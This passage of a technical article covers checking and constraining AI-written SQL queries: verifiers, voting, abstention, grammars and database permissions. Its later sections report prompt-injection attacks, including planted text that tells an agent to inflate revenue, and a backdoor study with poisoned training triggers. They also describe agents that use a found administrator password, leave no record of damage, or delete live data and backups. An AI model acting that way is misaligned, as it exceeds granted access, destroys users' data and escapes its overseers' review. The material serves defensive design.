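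A simpler method is to ask the model whether its query answers the question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught only 10.0% of the silent errors it had made when writing queries from a plain prompt. When Gong and colleagues asked for a confidence score instead and treated 0.5 or less as a rejection, it caught 2.7%. They attribute the low rates to models' tendency to favour their own output. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same model caught 43.0% of the errors it had made as part of DIN-SQL. Those errors were presumably easier to spot.

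Models can be much stricter judges of other systems' queries. *NL2SQL-BUGs* (2025) tested six models on 1,019 correct and 999 wrong queries from several Text-to-SQL systems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 86.2% of the wrong queries but also rejected 33.3% of the correct ones. At these rates, if only 100 of a system's 1,000 queries were wrong, Claude would flag about 86 wrong queries and 300 correct ones. Nearly four out of five warnings would be false, so users would soon ignore them.

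The study also asked the models to name the type of each error. Claude identified 71% of the cases where the query omitted a condition stated in the question, but none where the omitted condition was only implied, as the refund rule is. It identified 41% of the cases where the query used a wrong value and 38% of those where it included an unnecessary table. GPT-4o identified 14% of the cases with an omitted implied condition. These models date from 2024. Current models are probably better judges, but the errors in the queries they generate are also subtler.

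### Repairing a query without knowing the answer

Retrying after a database error can't repair any of the shop's three queries, because all of them run. It can even replace an error message with a wrong answer. Suppose the model writes `SUM(o.amount)` and also omits the refund condition. PostgreSQL reports that the column doesn't exist, the model changes `amount` to `total`, and the query now runs without the refund condition and returns 280.

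In self-correction, the model looks for mistakes in a query that has raised no error. SQLens helps the model by giving it a report on each problem detected, which identifies the suspicious clause and explains how to correct it. The model chooses the most serious problem and fixes only that one, and then the detectors run again. At the end, the model compares the original query with the revised one and keeps whichever fits the question better.

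| System | Self-correction: fixed | Self-correction: broke | SQLens: fixed | SQLens: broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 22 | 21 | 66 | 16 |
| CHESS | 23 | 11 | 40 | 12 |
| MAC-SQL | 39 | 27 | 78 | 18 |
| DIN-SQL | 233 | 24 | 303 | 20 |

With the plain prompt, self-correction raised the number of correct queries by only one. Fixing one problem at a time also helped. When SQLens gave the model all its reports at once, the model fixed 47 of the queries written with the plain prompt and broke 17.

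Repair becomes riskier as the original system improves, because there are fewer wrong queries to fix and more correct ones to break. If a share $a$ of the queries is correct, and repair fixes a share $f$ of the wrong ones and breaks a share $b$ of the correct ones, it helps only when

$$(1-a)\,f > a\,b \quad\text{or}\quad a < \frac{f}{f+b}$$

For the plain prompt, SQLens fixed 11.2% of the silent errors and broke 1.9% of the correct queries. At those rates, it would break more queries than it fixed once accuracy passed about 86%. For CHESS, the limit is about 88%. These limits are rough because better models would change both rates, but a company should count the broken queries as well as the fixed ones before it turns on automatic repair.

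### Translating back and testing on invented data

A separate verifier receives the question and the finished query but not the reasoning that produced it. In *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* (2026), Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues tested three verifiers at Google, all using Gemini 2.5 Pro. The simplest, a direct critique, prompts the model to say whether the query is right.

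The round-trip verifier translates the query back into a question. One model call receives only the SQL and the schema and writes the question that the query seems to answer. A second call rates how closely this matches the user's question from 1 to 5, and the verifier accepts the query if the score is at least 4. The first call must not include the user's question, because the model might repeat it and hide any mistake in the query.

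This method would probably miss all three of the shop's faulty queries. The one that returns 280 might become "What was the total value of orders from German customers in March 2026?", which is close to the manager's question. The translation of the search for `'Germany'` would match the question, and a short description of the query with the needless join might not mention that it counts an order twice. No grammar can block a query for French customers or for February, but the round trip should expose it because the translation would name the wrong country or month.

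The other method runs the query on a small invented database. A model reads the question and the schema, then either invents an answer and builds data to match it, or invents the data and works out the answer. It never has to write SQL. For the revenue question, it might invent this:

| Table | Invented rows |
|---|---|
| `customers` | Clara, DE |
| `orders` | Clara's paid order for 30 on 10 March |
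| `order_items` | a cup for 10 and a plate for 20, both in that order |

The expected answer is 30. The query with the needless join returns 60, so the verifier rejects it. If the schema includes a note that the column holds two-letter codes, the search for `'Germany'` returns NULL and also fails. Without that note, the model might invent a customer whose country is "Germany", and the faulty query would pass. The verifier catches the missing refund condition only if the invented data includes a refund and the expected answer excludes it.

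Alrashed and colleagues took queries that a leading generator wrote for Spider, BIRD and a smaller benchmark, KaggleDBQA. They labelled each query right or wrong by comparing its result with the reference query's. To pass a combination of verifiers, a query must pass each one. The times assume that the verifiers run one after another.

| Verifier | Wrong queries caught | Correct queries rejected | Time per query |
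|---|---|---|---|
| Direct critique | 22.5% | 6.2% | 8 s |
| Round trip | 34.2% | 15.8% | 41 s |
| Invented database | 40.5% | 16.9% | 51 s |
| Round trip and invented database | 59.8% | 30.5% | 93 s |
| All three | 63.6% | 32.6% | 101 s |

Verification therefore achieved the paper's headline figure, flagging 64% of the generator's errors, only by using all three verifiers and rejecting almost a third of the queries labelled correct. A minute and a half is also a long wait for one sales figure, though it may be acceptable for a monthly report.

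In a small manual review, the wrong queries that passed both the round-trip check and the invented-database check often left out a column or filtered too broadly, for example by using `OR` where the question required `AND`. The correct queries that these checks rejected often computed the answer in an unusual way.

### Faulty labels in the verifier tests

Many of the apparent false alarms were justified. The invented-database verifier rejected 1,067 of the benchmarks' own reference queries, and Alrashed and colleagues examined 90 of them by hand. In 63 cases, they found that the query was wrong or the question was ambiguous. One reference query for fires in North Carolina searched for `'NY'`. Another, for fires in 2000, had no condition on the year.

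The reference queries that the verifier rejected were more often faulty when it accepted the generated query for the same question (43 of 45) than when it rejected both (20 of 45).

The paper concludes that over two thirds of "generator failures" come from faulty labels, but its sample contained only reference queries that the verifier had already rejected, so it doesn't represent the generator's failures in general. When the groups are weighted by size, an estimated 63% of the rejected references are faulty, with a 99% confidence interval from 34% to 85%. *GBV-SQL* (2025), another system that translates queries back into words, provides similar evidence. A manual review of its failures on Spider's development questions found 183 in which the question or the reference query was at fault.

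Alrashed and colleagues used their sample to correct the invented-database verifier's scores. They estimate that it rejects about 4% of correct queries, not 17%, and catches about 59% of wrong ones, not 40%. If so, this verifier alone catches nearly as many errors as all three together seemed to, and it rarely rejects a correct query. The estimates are based on 90 judgements, so a company should check these rates on its own questions.

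### Checking the logical plan

A small trained model can check a query much faster than several calls to a large one. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Global Intent with Local Details*, built such a checker, HeroSQL. It uses the query's logical plan, the sequence of operations the database would carry out, such as filtering orders, joining them to customers and adding up totals. It also breaks the details of each operation, such as a filter condition, into a syntax tree. A neural network combines the plan and the syntax trees into one numerical representation of the query, compares it with a representation of the question, and estimates the probability that the query is wrong.

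Qiu and colleagues trained HeroSQL on queries written by a language model and on correct queries that a program had altered to make them wrong. The altered queries also show which operation is at fault, so HeroSQL can point to the suspicious step.

HeroSQL is still a weak detector. Given one wrong and one correct query from BIRD, it assigns the wrong one the higher error score 61.5% of the time with one underlying model and 63.5% with another, where guessing would achieve 50%. On Spider the figures are 67.3% and 69.3%. Removing both the plan and the syntax trees lowered the first BIRD figure by only about two points, to 59.2%.

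HeroSQL's feedback was more useful than a plain prompt's. GPT-4o answered 51.4% of BIRD's development questions correctly without correction. Accuracy fell to 49.1% when a prompted verifier decided which queries to revise, and rose to 53.2% with HeroSQL's feedback on individual steps. The corresponding figures for qwen-plus were 59.9%, 57.9% and 61.5%.

To save time, HeroSQL reduces the schema to table and column names. These names don't directly show that the shop stores Germany as `DE`, or that one order can have many lines. HeroSQL could still detect that `order_items` has little to do with the question.

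### Agreement among several queries

Another way to check an answer is to ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers. *Query and Conquer* (Borchmann and Wydmuch, 2025) runs several sampled queries and chooses the one whose result agrees best with the others. This let small models beat larger reasoning models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, at as little as a thirtieth of the cost. *Boundary-Aware NL2SQL* (2026) filters training data by agreement, accepting a query only if three samples are completely consistent.

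Voting works well against occasional slips. If 15% of the samples add the needless join and most of the others are right, the query that returns 160 loses the vote.

It fails when most samples share a mistake. All the samples come from the same model and the same prompt, so they also lack the same information. Suppose the prompt doesn't mention refunds, and 70% of the samples return 280, 20% return 80, and the rest return scattered figures. With 50 samples, 280 wins almost every time. A requirement that three samples agree doesn't help either:

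$$0.7^3 = 0.343 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.2^3 = 0.008$$

About 98% of the unanimous results would be the wrong figure. Drawing more samples increases the system's confidence in the model's most frequent answer, whether or not that answer is right. Using several different models removes some shared tendencies, but none of them has access to an unwritten rule.

Queries that search for the wrong value can appear to agree. One sampled query might look for `'Germany'`, another for `'GERMANY'` and a third for `'DEU'`. All three return NULL, so a program that compares results counts them as agreeing, and they could outvote two correct queries. A system that votes on results should therefore treat empty results separately and check the queries' filters before counting them as agreement.

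### Clarifying questions and plain descriptions

Disagreement among the samples can show when to ask the user. If some return 280 and others 80, a program can compare the queries, find that they differ in the refund condition, and ask, "Should revenue include refunded orders?" The manager can answer this without knowing SQL. But if every sample returns 280, there is no disagreement to trigger a question.

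Alrashed and colleagues argue that ambiguous questions need different treatment from those the database can't answer. The system can only decline a question that needs a missing column, but if a question has two readings, it can ask which one the user meant or show both answers with their meanings.

A plain description lets the user check the interpretation even when the system hasn't noticed a problem. It should come from the query and not from the question, for the same reason that the round-trip translator must not see the question. Asked to explain its answer, a model may describe the query it meant to write. An ordinary program can produce a reliable description from the parsed query:

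```
Total value of orders: 280
  customer country:  DE
  order date:        1 to 31 March 2026
  order status:      any (paid, refunded)
```

The program adds the last line because `status` has only two values and the query doesn't filter on it. A missing condition is hard to notice in SQL, but "any (paid, refunded)" shows the manager that it is missing. People would stop reading such lines, however, if there were too many.

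The description wouldn't reveal the double count, but the interface could list the rows behind the total, and the manager would see order 10 twice. Similarly, *DIY*, a tool from Microsoft researchers, shows users a small, relevant part of the database and an explanation of the query so that they can roughly work out the answer themselves. In an exploratory study with 12 people, some had trouble following the explanations of joins, according to Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*.

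### Whether people notice wrong queries

Reading a query's SQL doesn't guarantee that errors will be caught, even by people who know SQL. Ipeirotis and Zheng gave 20 analysts and students with SQL skills 12 questions from BIRD. Half of the participants wrote their own SQL, and the other half used a commercial tool based on GPT-4o that showed them its query to check and edit. The tool's users were 31% faster but answered 46% of the questions correctly, compared with 64% for those who wrote their own. With so few participants, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and the tool timed out on 11 questions for one participant.

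Thirty-four of the tool users' 65 wrong answers came from queries that ran and returned a plausible result. In one task, users had to find how many authors were named Adam. Four of the ten submitted a query that matched "Adam" anywhere in the name, so it also counted authors called Adams and returned 39 instead of 21. In the recordings clear enough to analyse, positive remarks during a task didn't reliably predict a correct answer, so a user's satisfaction is poor evidence that the query is right.

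Once people know that a query is wrong, they still struggle to repair it. In *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024), 26 people, nine of them SQL novices, tried to correct queries that were all faulty. They could edit the SQL directly or use one of three aids:

| Method | Queries repaired |
|---|---|
| Editing the SQL directly | 55% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 56% |
| Diagram of the query | 60% |
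| Dialogue with the system | 53% |

The differences could easily be due to chance. Participants liked the step-by-step explanations best, and most said they helped find errors, but half didn't find them useful for fixing errors. Sixteen of the 26 ranked the dialogue as the least useful method, partly because it introduced new errors while fixing old ones. The dialogue used a model from an earlier generation, so one built today would probably make fewer mistakes.

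A better interface can help users check a query. *SQLucid* (2024) explains the query in ordinary language, shows the result of each step, and highlights how the explanation matches the data. Users can edit the explanation, and the system changes the query accordingly. Ipeirotis and Zheng report that the 30 participants completed 85% of their tasks correctly with SQLucid, compared with 67% with DIY and 56% with the older dialogue system. The gap between novices and experts also narrowed.

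Explanations can also change how much people rely on a model, and more reliance is good only if the query is right. In *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations* (2024), a study with about 100 participants, explanations that revealed more about the model's decisions often led people to rely on it more, and those that revealed little led them to rely on it less. In a pilot study with 20 people, *MiXQL* (Schelhorn, Hohenloechter and Maedche, 2025) found that explanations greatly improved understanding of joins and subqueries but did little for simple queries. The query that returns 280 is fairly simple, and the difficulty is remembering refunds, not understanding the SQL.

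None of these studies directly measures how often a manager without SQL skills would notice a wrong figure in everyday work. Participants in the repair study were told that something was wrong, a warning real systems can't give. But business users might find more errors in data they know well, as *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) points out. Until someone measures that rate, a company shouldn't count on user review as its main safeguard.

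### Declining to answer

If a check rejects a query and nobody is available to correct it, the system can abstain. This prevents some wrong answers but also withholds some correct ones. The figures from Alrashed and colleagues show the exchange for 1,000 questions, with a generator that gets 73% right:

| Verifier | Answered | Right answers | Wrong answers | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 730 | 270 | 0 |
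| Direct critique | 895 | 684 | 211 | 105 |
| Invented database | 722 | 574 | 148 | 278 |
| All three | 592 | 492 | 100 | 408 |

With all three verifiers, users receive 170 fewer wrong answers but also 238 fewer right ones. About 17% of the answers they receive are still wrong.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Give each right answer one point, deduct $X$ points for each wrong one, and count a declined question as zero. All three verifiers together then beat having none when

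$$492 - 100X > 730 - 270X$$

or when $X$ is greater than 1.4. An analyst exploring ideas may lose little from a wrong figure and prefer more answers. For a figure in a tax return, a wrong answer could easily do ten times as much harm as a right one does good.

With $X = 10$, however, even the strictest combination scores −508, and a system that declined every question would do better with zero. If $a$ is the accuracy of the answers that the system gives, answering is worthwhile only when

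$$a > \frac{X}{X+1}$$

For $X = 10$, the accuracy must exceed 91%, but the three verifiers reach 83%. The true accuracy is probably higher, since some benchmark labels are faulty, and stronger generators now exist. The formula is still a useful test of whether a system is ready for a particular purpose. The accuracy must be measured with trustworthy labels, because Liu and colleagues' certificate that at most 10% of answers would be wrong did not hold when experts judged the queries.

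Systems can also decline to answer before they write a query. *Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention* (2025) has the system do this while it chooses tables and columns, since a query without the right columns can't be correct. The paper counts refusals where the system would have been wrong separately from those where it could have been right. A company should track both, because if unnecessary refusals increase, people may go back to guessing or to old spreadsheets.

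A refusal is more useful if it includes the reason. A manager who reads "No customer has the country 'Germany'; the column contains DE and FR" can correct the question at once. If the verifier found only that the result didn't match its invented data, the system can pass the question and the query to an analyst.

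## Limiting what a valid query can do

All three of these statements are valid in the shop's database:

```sql
DELETE FROM order_items;

SELECT placed_on, total FROM orders WHERE customer_id = 2;

SELECT COUNT(*) FROM order_items AS a, order_items AS b, order_items AS c;
```

The `DELETE` erases every order line. The query for customer 2 returns Ben's order, which is a leak if Anna is asking. The last query counts every combination of three order lines. That is 64 with the shop's four lines, but with a million lines it would be 10¹⁸, and the query would keep the server busy until somebody cancelled it.

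### What a grammar can enforce

Suppose the shop adds an assistant to its website so that customers can ask about their orders. Two grammar rules prevent much of the harm:

```
query  → SELECT columns FROM source filter LIMIT 100 ;
source → orders | order_items
```

Here `filter` is an optional `WHERE` condition. The first rule makes every statement a `SELECT` with a row limit, so the model can't write `DELETE`. The second leaves out `customers`, so the model can't read names. Subqueries have to follow the same rules. `columns` should allow only a short list of functions, because some PostgreSQL functions can change data or settings within a `SELECT`.

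*GRID* (2026) uses a separate grammar for each role in a company, so the model can't generate a `DELETE` for a role with read-only rights. *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (2026) applies access rules to individual columns during generation.

A row limit can cause a silent error. If the limit is 100 rows, a customer with 250 orders who asks for a full list would get only 100 and no warning. The program can instead fetch up to 101 rows, display the first 100, and show a notice that there are more if the 101st exists.

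The rules can't limit a user to her own rows, because Anna's query for her own orders has the same form as her query for Ben's. A program could write her customer number into a new grammar for each session, but that would protect only the queries generated with that grammar. The two rules do block the triple count, since `source` is a single table. Most applications need joins, though, and how long a join takes depends on the data. A grammar also can't separate legitimate requests from illegitimate ones, because a marketing manager and a thief would need the same query to list all customers.

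### Access rules in the prompt

A developer could instead put the access rules in the prompt. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei et al., 2026) tested this on three benchmarks. Each question was paired with one randomly chosen user role, and the test was repeated five times with new random pairs. Each prompt listed the columns and operations the role was allowed to use, and the model had to write a permitted query or refuse. The table shows the percentage of all questions on which models broke the rules. LiveSQLBench, the hardest of the three, includes administrative tasks.

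| Model | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6% | 10.5% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 21.2% | 35.3% |
| Snowflake-R1-7B | 48.7% | 65.1% | 82.0% |

Refusal was the correct response to about 65% of the BIRD pairs, so Snowflake-R1-7B, a model specialised in SQL, seems to have answered nearly every forbidden question. Some models reached the correct decision in their reasoning but still wrote a forbidden query. Newer models may do better, but even a rate of 2.6% is too high for customer records.

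Simpler rules seem easier to follow. Ye (2026), in *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?*, gave agents questions about payments data that only required analysis. Agents without declared rules submitted 166 data-changing statements and corrupted the data twice. Agents with a list of forbidden operations submitted none, and the program that enforced the list never had to intervene. But these agents also had different tools, and nobody was trying to trick them.

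### Limits inside the database

A database can enforce access rules on every query, whoever or whatever wrote it. In PostgreSQL, the website assistant could have an account like this:

```sql
CREATE ROLE assistant LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON orders, order_items TO assistant;
ALTER ROLE assistant SET statement_timeout = '5s';

ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY own_orders ON orders TO assistant
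  USING (customer_id = current_setting('shop.customer')::integer);
```

The account can only read the two tables, so a `DELETE` fails with error 42501 (insufficient privilege). PostgreSQL cancels any statement that runs for more than five seconds. The policy uses row-level security, which adds a condition to every query on a table. When Anna logs in, the website sets `shop.customer`, so a query for Ben's orders returns nothing. The `order_items` table needs its own policy. Because a session can change both the time limit and `shop.customer`, the program must also reject generated queries that try to change them.

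Each kind of limit contains a different failure:

| Limit | What it contains | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only account | A query that would change or delete data | A wrong answer from any table the account can read |
| Row-level security | A missing or wrong condition on whose rows to return | A wrong figure from the user's own rows |
| View | Use of hidden columns, or a missing condition that the view already includes | A wrong filter on the visible columns |
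| Time and cost limits | A join that would block the server for hours | Many short queries in a row |
| Bound parameters | A text value that the database would read as a command | A wrong value, such as `'FR'` |

*SQL Query Engine* (2026) combines a read-only connection with a limit on returned rows, 50 by default. An account without write permission is safer than a read-only connection alone, because a session can leave read-only mode.

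A view can also prevent an accounting mistake. If the manager's assistant can read only a view of unrefunded orders, the query that omits the refund condition returns 80 instead of 280. But by default, PostgreSQL reads a view's tables with the permissions of the view's owner, so the row policy above wouldn't apply to queries made through the view.

Row-level security can also cause silent errors. If a regional manager who is allowed to see only German orders asks for the company's total revenue, the database returns 80 instead of the true total of 170. The interface should therefore state which rows the answer covers.

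A program can use PostgreSQL's `EXPLAIN` to estimate how much work a query will take, and reject the query before it runs if the estimate is too high. The estimates can be far off, so a time limit is still necessary. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called LAMBDA that had no way to cancel a query. It started a join that paired every row of one 13.8-million-row table with every row of another, and it didn't respond for 30 minutes.

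Bound parameters are the standard defence against SQL injection, in which, as *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) explains, a database reads a user's input as part of a command instead of as data. The program sends the query with a placeholder and the value separately:

```sql
SELECT id FROM customers WHERE name = $1;   -- value: O'Brien
```

PostgreSQL parses a parameterized query without its values, so nothing in a value can become a command. This works well when a compiler or a stored template supplies the SQL and the model only fills in values. If the model writes the whole query, a user's words can influence every part of it.

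### Text that steers the model

In *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023) tested how far this influence goes by building a job website with a chatbot. The chatbot used LangChain, a library for connecting language models to databases and other tools, and its database account had full permissions. With LangChain's standard prompt, it ran whatever a user asked for, including a command to delete a table. The researchers then told the model not to change data or reveal other users' records, and found wordings that bypassed both instructions in all 30 repetitions.

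Stored text could do the same. An outsider could hide instructions in a job advert, and the model might follow them when an innocent user asked about jobs. Every model in the study that could write well-formed queries was vulnerable.

For a later version of the study, *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*, Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues (2025) hired testers, who found such weaknesses in all five real applications they examined. Among the defences the researchers tested, a parser that accepts only `SELECT` stopped attempts to change data. Rewriting queries so that they read only the user's own rows, much as row-level security does, stopped attempts to read other people's records. Each of these two defences took less than two milliseconds on average.

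Neither defence helps when planted text changes the chatbot's answer but not the query. To address this, Pedro and colleagues had a second model inspect the results before the chatbot read them. It caught 99.55% of 1,120 malicious texts, missing about five, and flagged none of 150 harmless results. However, an attacker can keep trying. A language model wrote some of the malicious texts, and a determined person might write ones that are harder to detect.

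The 2026 tests by Wang and colleagues covered six systems, including the commercial products Databricks Genie and Google BigQuery. None blocked every attack. Databricks stopped almost all attempts to make it take unauthorised actions, while BigQuery let through up to 24%, depending on the method. Two methods of planting misleading evidence succeeded 80% to 88% of the time against both products. In one of the paper's examples, a planted file contains an instruction to multiply all revenue by 1.5. The shop's manager would see 120 instead of 80, even though no query broke an access rule.

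Replacing the model in one open-source system with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash changed which attacks worked, but no model stopped every attack.

A user can also combine the results of permitted queries to work out data they aren't allowed to see. Suppose an analyst may see totals but not individual customers' spending. If total revenue from France and Germany is 170 and French revenue is 90, German revenue must be 80. If Anna is the only German customer, the analyst now knows that she spent 80. Limits on single queries don't prevent this, so Wang and colleagues recommend tracking what a whole session has revealed.

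### Poisoned training data

The model itself may be the source of harmful queries. In *Are Your LLM-based Text-to-SQL Models Secure?*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on data that paired a few questions containing a hidden trigger with harmful queries. With only 0.44% of the training data poisoned, one model wrote a harmful query for 79.4% of the questions with the trigger, and its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 61.5% to 56.3%. With 4.47% poisoned, the attack worked up to 85.8% of the time and accuracy stayed at 60.9%, so a user would hardly notice the change.

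Further training on clean data didn't remove the fault. Two SQL checkers missed every harmful query, and a review of 189 rules from a third found none that would catch them. Such tools mostly look for poor style and coding mistakes, so a purpose-built filter might do better. All the models were small, with at most eight billion parameters.

The limits inside the database apply even if the poisoning goes undetected. Some of the harmful queries left out a filter, but row-level security would still restrict their results. Others stalled the server, and a time limit would stop them. Others added a command to delete a table, which a read-only account can't run.

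### Queries that change data

After a wrong answer, the data is still intact and somebody can ask again. A wrong update affects every later query and may destroy the information needed to reverse it. Suppose the manager asks the assistant to refund the order Anna placed on 5 March:

```sql
UPDATE orders SET status = 'refunded'
WHERE placed_on >= '2026-03-05';
-- changes 3 orders, should change 1
```

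Setting all three orders back to `paid` would be wrong too, because Anna really had returned the desk.

*Soteria* (2026), a system that enforces rules on AI agents, requires a `WHERE` clause in every `UPDATE` and `DELETE`. The faulty update has one, so it would pass. Database constraints catch other mistakes, such as a negative total or an unknown status. *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (2026) argues for putting business rules there, after finding that model-written inserts and updates would have broken those rules without raising an error. Stating one rule in the prompt led to more checks but also lengthened the average statement from 16 words to 153.

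A preview would expose the mistake in the refund. The program opens a transaction, a group of changes that the database can cancel together. It runs the update, records the affected rows and rolls everything back. The manager then sees this:

| Order | Customer | Placed on | Status now | Status after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Anna | 5 March | paid | refunded |
| 11 | Anna | 20 March | refunded | refunded |
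| 12 | Ben | 7 March | paid | refunded |

A person can see that Ben's order doesn't belong there without knowing SQL. *AskDB* (2025) asks for confirmation before any change to the data, but confirmation is only useful if the person can see what will change. Once the manager approves order 10, the program should update that order by its number, and only if its status is still `paid`. Rolling back a transaction can't undo an email or a payment the program has already sent.

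Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, tested such safeguards against 22 scripted mistakes on four relational databases. Rolling back a transaction restored a deleted table in PostgreSQL and SQLite but not in MySQL or MariaDB, which commit the deletion immediately. Accounts that could edit rows but not drop or alter tables prevented every table deletion, a quarter of the mass deletions and none of the mass updates. Backups, combined with a log of later changes where the database keeps one, recovered all the protected rows.

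In a second experiment, small models, most with up to 12 billion parameters, worked as agents on databases. When an agent with limited rights found an administrator's password in a table, it used it in 24 of 106 trials. In at least a fifth of the trials with damage, the agent left no usable account of what it had done, mostly because it ran out of steps. The record of changes should therefore come from the database. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) also recommends logging the model's decisions, which helps trace a bad change to the request behind it.

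The agent should not be able to delete the backups. Kaya and colleagues report that in April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS found an access token with excessive permissions and deleted the storage that held both the live database and its backups. The hosting provider recovered the data from its own copies.
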